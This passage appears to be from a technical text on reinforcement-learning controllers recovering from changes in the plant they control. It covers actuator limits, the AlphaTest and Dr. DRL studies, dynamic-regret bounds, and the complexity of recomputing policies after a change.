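|---|---|---|---|
| The plant can't do the task | No | No | Repair, or a lower target |
| The learner runs out of budget | Yes | Sometimes | More data or a better algorithm |
| The plant changes too fast | No | Yes | Slower change, a forecast or a faster sensor |
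| The data don't reveal the change | No | Yes | Test commands or a new sensor |

Most experiments record only whether a controller recovered, so their failures can mix several of these causes.

### What a weakened plant can still do

If commands to the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t) must stay between −1 and 1, no controller can stop an error larger than 10b from growing. At a distance x from the target, the plant adds 0.1x to the error at each step, and the strongest command removes only b. As b falls from 1 to 0.1, the largest error that a controller can hold falls from 10 to 1.

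Once x exceeds the limit of 10b, the excess grows by 10 per cent a step even under the strongest command. At b = 0.1, a plant that starts at x = 1.5 is 0.5 over the limit, and the excess doubles about every seven steps. Neither retraining the controller nor estimating b perfectly would prevent this growth.

Disturbances lower the limit further. If an outside force can push the plant by up to d at each step, the largest error a controller can guarantee to hold is 10(b − d). With b = 0.1 and d = 0.05, it is 0.5. If d is as large as b, the controller can't guarantee to hold even the smallest error. Tests in calm weather can therefore miss an actuator that is too worn to control the plant in wind.

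Inside the limit, recovery is possible but may take longer than the task allows. At full strength, one command brings the plant from x = 0.9 to the target. At b = 0.1, the same recovery takes 25 steps, with the command at or near its maximum for almost all of them. A 20-step deadline would make the task impossible for the weakened plant, although it would reach the target five steps later.

### Searching for the adaptation frontier

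Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, used a program called AlphaTest to search for the adaptation frontier, the boundary in parameter space between plant changes that a learner can recover from by retraining and those it can't. Each check requires a complete round of retraining, so testing every combination of parameters would take far too long. AlphaTest instead searches in three stages.

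1. For each parameter, it doubles or halves the value, whichever makes the task harder, until the frozen policy fails. This stage needs no retraining, and it gives the program a step size for the parameter.
2. It moves away from the original settings in growing steps, retraining the policy at each new combination, until retraining fails.
3. It then searches between the failure and a nearby success, halving the gap each time, until the two combinations differ by no more than a small percentage, such as 5 per cent.

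The last pair has one point on each side of the frontier. The program repeats the search in other directions, estimates results for untested combinations by averaging those of their neighbours, and calculates the share of the grid in which retraining succeeds.

Retraining counts as a success if the average reward comes within 20 per cent of the original. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, losing one point per step. The task counts as solved at an average of −110, so a 20 per cent tolerance allows about 132 steps. The learner has half of the original training time. Biagiola and Tonella retrained three times at each combination and required success in at least two runs. The program scores the policy on 20 episodes several times during retraining and stops at the first pass, so a policy that did well only briefly could count as recovered.

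They tested PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DQN on four standard tasks, namely MountainCar, CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm). In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of the grid in which retraining succeeded when two parameters varied. The second is the percentage of those successes in which the retrained policy still scored within 5 per cent of its old score on the original task.

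| Task | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 29 / 95 | 12 / 86 | 27 / 76 |
| Pendulum | 3.0 / 80 | 5.0 / 85 | 1.4 / 88 |
| MountainCar | 1.0 / 55 | 0.2 / 82 | 0.4 / 80 |
| Acrobot | 1.0 / 100 | 0.9 / 93 | 0.9 / 100 |

On CartPole, changes in pole length mattered much more than changes in friction. All three algorithms adapted to the highest friction tested, but none adapted to a pole length setting of 4.0, eight times the original. A single measure of how far the dynamics had drifted would not have shown this difference.

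On MountainCar, the algorithms that adapted more also forgot more. PPO adapted successfully in the largest part of the grid but lost the original skill in almost half of those cases. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that SAC and DQN forgot less because they kept the replay buffer from their original training. There was no such trade-off on CartPole, where PPO adapted the most and forgot the least.

AlphaTest found significantly more frontier pairs than random sampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and algorithm, with a similar number of trials. But AlphaTest assumes that a task gets steadily harder as a parameter moves in one direction. This assumption suits a weakening motor better than a robot with a natural rhythm, where a middle value of the parameter may be the hardest.

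### Two failures with different causes

The percentages in the table depend on both the learners and what the plants can do. Physical analysis can separate these effects in some cases.

On MountainCar, no controller can solve most of the grid. In the simulator's units, climbing from the valley floor to the flag takes energy equal to 0.666 times the gravity setting. The standard task caps the car's speed at 0.07, so its kinetic energy at the bottom is at most 0.07²/2 = 0.00245. At its normal force of 0.001, the engine can add about 0.00102 on the way up. The car therefore cannot reach the flag once gravity exceeds about 0.0052, roughly twice its normal value of 0.0025.

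AlphaTest's grid extends far beyond that point. Its upper limit for each rising parameter is four times the value at which the frozen policy first failed, and that failure value is at least twice the original. The gravity axis therefore reaches at least eight times normal gravity, or 0.02. At least 84 per cent of the axis lies above 0.0052, and lowering engine force, the other parameter, only makes the climb harder. Even a perfect learner could therefore not have scored more than about 16 per cent on this grid. PPO's 1 per cent is still well below that ceiling, but the shortfall is much smaller than it would be against a maximum of 100 per cent.

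In CartPole, by contrast, the plant could do the task, so all three failures were failures of learning. A long pole responds less to the cart's movements than a short one, but it also falls more slowly, and the two effects largely cancel. The main difficulty is that the cart has to travel further to correct the same lean. With the standard masses, no friction and a length setting of 4.0, the equations of motion give a simple linear controller that makes errors die away with a time constant of one second. From the worst permitted starting position, it moves the cart about 1.4 units, inside the limit of 2.4, and uses about 4 of the available 10 newtons. PPO and DQN could only push at full force to the left or right, but alternating quickly between the two has nearly the same effect as a gentler push.

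Part of the problem was the training budget. Biagiola and Tonella repeated the search with the full original training time, using the worst-performing algorithm on each task.

| Task and algorithm | Growth of the area where retraining succeeds | Fall in the share that keeps the original skill |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, SAC | 47% | 3% |
| Pendulum, DQN | 44% | 13% |
| MountainCar, SAC | 23% | 21% |
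| Acrobot, DQN | 24% | 4% |

On average, doubling the training budget enlarged the successful area by 35 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the changes that the learners could handle with the larger budget had counted as failures with the smaller one. The longer training also made them forget more. Biagiola and Tonella did not try a still larger budget, so the true limit may be higher, although a network that has lost plasticity might gain nothing from more training.

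### Resetting little-used neurons

A better learning method can also widen the range of drift from which a controller can recover, without a larger retraining budget. Haj Yahmed, Bouchoucha and colleagues (2023), in *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, introduced Dr. DRL, which erases part of the network before retraining. They reason that a trained network's most active neurons hold its main problem-solving skills, while the less active ones hold details of the original plant that are unlikely to carry over.

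Before deployment, Dr. DRL records how strongly each neuron responds to observations from the original training. After a change, it gives the least active neurons in each layer new random weights. These weights are much smaller than usual, which makes the training updates smaller, so the reset neurons learn slowly at first while the active ones adapt at full speed. Continual backpropagation, described earlier, also replaces neurons that contribute little, but it does so throughout training, while Dr. DRL resets them only once, in response to a change.

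In one MountainCar example, gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.004 and engine force from 0.001 to 0.0012. A DQN policy needed 236 episodes and 436 seconds to recover with ordinary retraining, and 185 episodes and 273 seconds with Dr. DRL.

The full comparison covered CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot with the same three algorithms. For each algorithm, Haj Yahmed and colleagues trained ten policies and exposed them to six changes of varying severity. On MountainCar and Acrobot they accepted a loss of 20 per cent, as Biagiola and Tonella had done. The table groups the cases by which method succeeded.

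| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both methods succeeded | 35% |
| Only Dr. DRL succeeded | 20% |
| Only ordinary retraining succeeded | 4% |
| Neither succeeded | 41% |

Ordinary retraining succeeded in 39 per cent of cases and Dr. DRL in 55 per cent. Dr. DRL also cut recovery time by 19 per cent on average, although PPO on CartPole took about 20 per cent longer to recover with it.

Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Dr. DRL has two extra settings, the share of neurons to reset and the scale of their new weights. Haj Yahmed and colleagues considered five values of each and chose the best for each task. They reset half of the neurons on CartPole but only a tenth on the other two tasks, with weights a thousand times smaller. Ordinary retraining had no equivalent settings to adjust, and the study doesn't describe using a separate set of changes to choose Dr. DRL's values. An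 operator facing a new fault would have to pick both values without knowing which would work best.

A success by any method proves that the plant could still do the task. Ordinary retraining therefore failed because of the learner in the 20 per cent of cases that only Dr. DRL solved, which make up about a third of ordinary retraining's failures. Likewise, the plant did not cause Dr. DRL's failures in the 4 per cent of cases that only ordinary retraining solved.

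The remaining 41 per cent could be impossible tasks, failures of both learners, or a mixture. Haj Yahmed and colleagues conclude that such cases need training from scratch or a redesigned algorithm, but neither would help a car whose speed cap keeps it from reaching the flag. In these unsolved cases, Dr. DRL earned more reward than ordinary retraining for seven of the nine task-algorithm pairs. Ordinary retraining had therefore not reached the best possible reward for those pairs, but the gain doesn't show that the required score was achievable.

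The success rates in both studies depend on which changes were tested, so they don't predict success rates for machines in service. Haj Yahmed and colleagues chose changes from both sides of the frontier that Biagiola and Tonella had found. Both methods would have scored higher with milder changes and lower with more severe ones. Similarly, the share of AlphaTest's grid that a learner can handle shrinks if the designer widens the grid.

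### Finding out whether the task is still possible

Dynamic regret would distinguish poor learning from a reduction in what the plant can achieve, but both studies judge success by comparing the retrained policy's reward with what the old policy earned on the original plant. If no policy can earn more than 70 per cent of the original reward on a weakened plant, even a perfect learner fails the 20 per cent rule.

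One successful controller is enough to prove that a task is possible, whether it is a policy trained from scratch for a long time, a planner with full access to the simulated physics, or a formula worked out by hand, as for the long pole. Repeated failure does not prove that a task is impossible, because every method tried may have the same weakness. That proof requires an argument based on the plant itself, such as the energy limit on MountainCar or the 10b limit of the weakened actuator.

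Some recent experiments on harder plants included a controller trained from scratch on the changed plant for comparison, and others did not. Orsula and colleagues trained such controllers on damaged space robots, and the comparison shows that the later decline of their retrained policies was a failure of learning rather than a limit of the damaged robots. Yang and colleagues had no such comparison for a walker that had lost 70 per cent of its actuator strength, so its poor performance could be due to the limits of either the walker or the learners.

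### Changes that outrun the controller

A controller can also fail when the plant is controllable and the learner is perfect, because the controller only has information about the plant's past. For example, in the system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), the actuator strength b is either 1 or −1, and the command u(t) can be arbitrarily large. At each step, b changes sign with probability p. The controller always learns the latest sign exactly, but it has to choose its next command before it can tell whether the sign has changed again.

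If the controller assumes that the sign has stayed the same and applies a gain k, the error is multiplied by 1.1 − k with probability 1 − p, and by 1.1 + k with probability p. The average squared error is smallest when k = 1.1(1 − 2p). Even then, each step multiplies it by

4.84·p(1 − p).

This factor is 0.44 when p is 0.1, and 0.77 when p is 0.2. It passes 1 at a p of about 0.29, or one reversal every three and a half steps on average. Beyond that point, no controller that relies on past signs can keep the average squared error from growing. At a p of 0.5, past signs say nothing about the next one, and the best command is zero. A controller that knew each sign in advance would bring the error to zero in one step at any value of p. (Above 0.71 the plant becomes controllable again, because reversals are then so frequent that the controller can expect one.)

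More training would not help between these two values. The operator would have to slow the reversals, predict them, or measure the sign before issuing each command.

Most plants drift far more slowly, but learning a whole policy also takes far longer than learning one sign. A lower bound on dynamic regret makes this comparison precise for problems with finitely many states and actions. The proof uses a process that changes just as the learner is catching up.

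Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the next state is random, whatever the learner does. Rewards are noisy and lie between 0 and 1. In every state, one action has a mean reward ε higher than the others. Detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, so finding the best action in every state takes about SA/ε² steps. If the best actions change every SA/ε² steps, the learner spends a large part of each period without knowing which they are, so its regret over T steps is at least on the order of εT.

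Each switch changes the rewards by ε, and there are Tε²/(SA) switches. The variation budget is therefore Δ = Tε³/(SA), which gives ε = (SAΔ/T)^(1/3). In terms of the budget, the regret is at least of the order of

(SAΔ)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

The same argument applies to drift in the dynamics if the better action is more likely to lead to a rewarding state, instead of yielding a larger reward itself.

No algorithm can avoid this loss, but one existing algorithm comes close to this lower bound. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) cites an upper bound of S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·Δ^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The powers of S, A, Δ and T match the lower bound, so a better algorithm could improve only the dependence on H and the smaller factors.

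If the plant drifts by a fixed amount v per step, the total drift Δ over T steps is vT, and the average loss per step is at least of the order of (SAv)^(1/3), however long the controller runs. With S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and a drift of one millionth per step, this is, ignoring constant factors, about 0.1, or a tenth of the largest reward. Learning a difference of that size takes about 100,000 steps, during which the plant also drifts by 0.1. Halving the loss requires drift eight times slower.

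The bound describes the worst case, in which each state must be learned separately. In a real robot, a weak motor affects every posture in a similar way, so a few movements can reveal how the fault affects all of them. This shared structure lets rapid motor adaptation respond in half a second, while a learner that treated every state as unrelated would need far longer. The bound is most relevant to plants whose faults are local and irregular.

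### Changes that come to light too late

When normal operation can't reveal a change, even a perfectly informative test command may come too late. Suppose the limited actuator from earlier has a strength of either 0.5 or −0.5. A controller designed for the correct sign could hold any error up to 5. If the sign is unknown, any first command will fail to counter the error under one of the two signs, and the error will then grow by at least 10 per cent, which can take it past 5.

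If the error starts above 4.55, that growth takes it past 5, where recovery is impossible. A controller that already knows the sign can therefore save the plant when the error starts between 4.55 and 5, but one that must first test for the sign cannot guarantee to. The same test would be harmless near the target, so an operator who expects such faults should test for them while the machine has room to recover and before any task depends on the result.

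### How hard it is to recompute a policy

A learner that knows exactly what has changed must still work out how to respond. Papadimitriou and Peng studied how much computation this takes. They considered a decision process with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, in which each update alters a single action in a single state. An update can change the reward or move some probability from one possible next state to another. After every update, the program must approximate the best return available from the starting state.

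Papadimitriou and Peng proved that, in the worst case, the average computing time per update over a long series of updates is nearly proportional to S × A × H. That is close to the size of the whole problem, so updating after one small change could take almost as long as starting again. The result holds even if the program only has to distinguish a best return of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. They took this as a sign that restarting may be better than updating.

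But the proof assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a standard logic puzzle called k-SAT. The goal of the puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most k of the variables. According to SETH, as k grows, no method can be substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices.

The theorem on updating policies rules out a fast method only if SETH is true. SETH is false, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the running time as 2 to the power of O(n·log log n/√(log n)).

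This does not make fast updating possible. The proof first used SETH to argue that the following problem is hard: given two large collections of sets, decide whether any set in one collection lies entirely inside a set in the other, or whether all the overlaps are tiny. It then turned this into a control problem, in which the controller's available choices correspond to the first collection and a series of small changes to the process runs through the second, one set at a time. A fast way to update the best return would therefore also solve the set problem quickly.

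Only the first step has lost its support. The second step never used SETH, and a faster algorithm for k-SAT does not by itself give a faster one for the set problem. Someone who has other reasons to think the set problem is hard can still conclude that updating is hard, but the hardness of the set problem is now a separate assumption.

The refutation has not yet affected computing speeds in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the version of the algorithm with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But a hardness theorem that assumes ETH needs it to hold for all input sizes, so the refutation removes that support completely.

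Two related results still hold because they do not depend on SETH. First, changing one action can alter the best choice in almost every other state, so a program that stores its policy as an explicit table can need time proportional to the table's size to rewrite it. Second, Papadimitriou and Peng also showed that adding a new action is much easier than changing an existing one, because the computing time depends on H and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. Adding an action can never lower the best achievable return, whereas changing one can raise or lower it. In this sense, it is easier to plan for the addition of a spare thruster than for the weakening of an old one.

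The lower bound on regret also holds, because it comes from the number of noisy trials needed to detect a difference, not from computing time. For a robot in service, trials are usually scarcer than computing time. Papadimitriou and Peng assume that the program learns of each change exactly and at once, so it avoids the wear, delay and risk involved in detecting changes.
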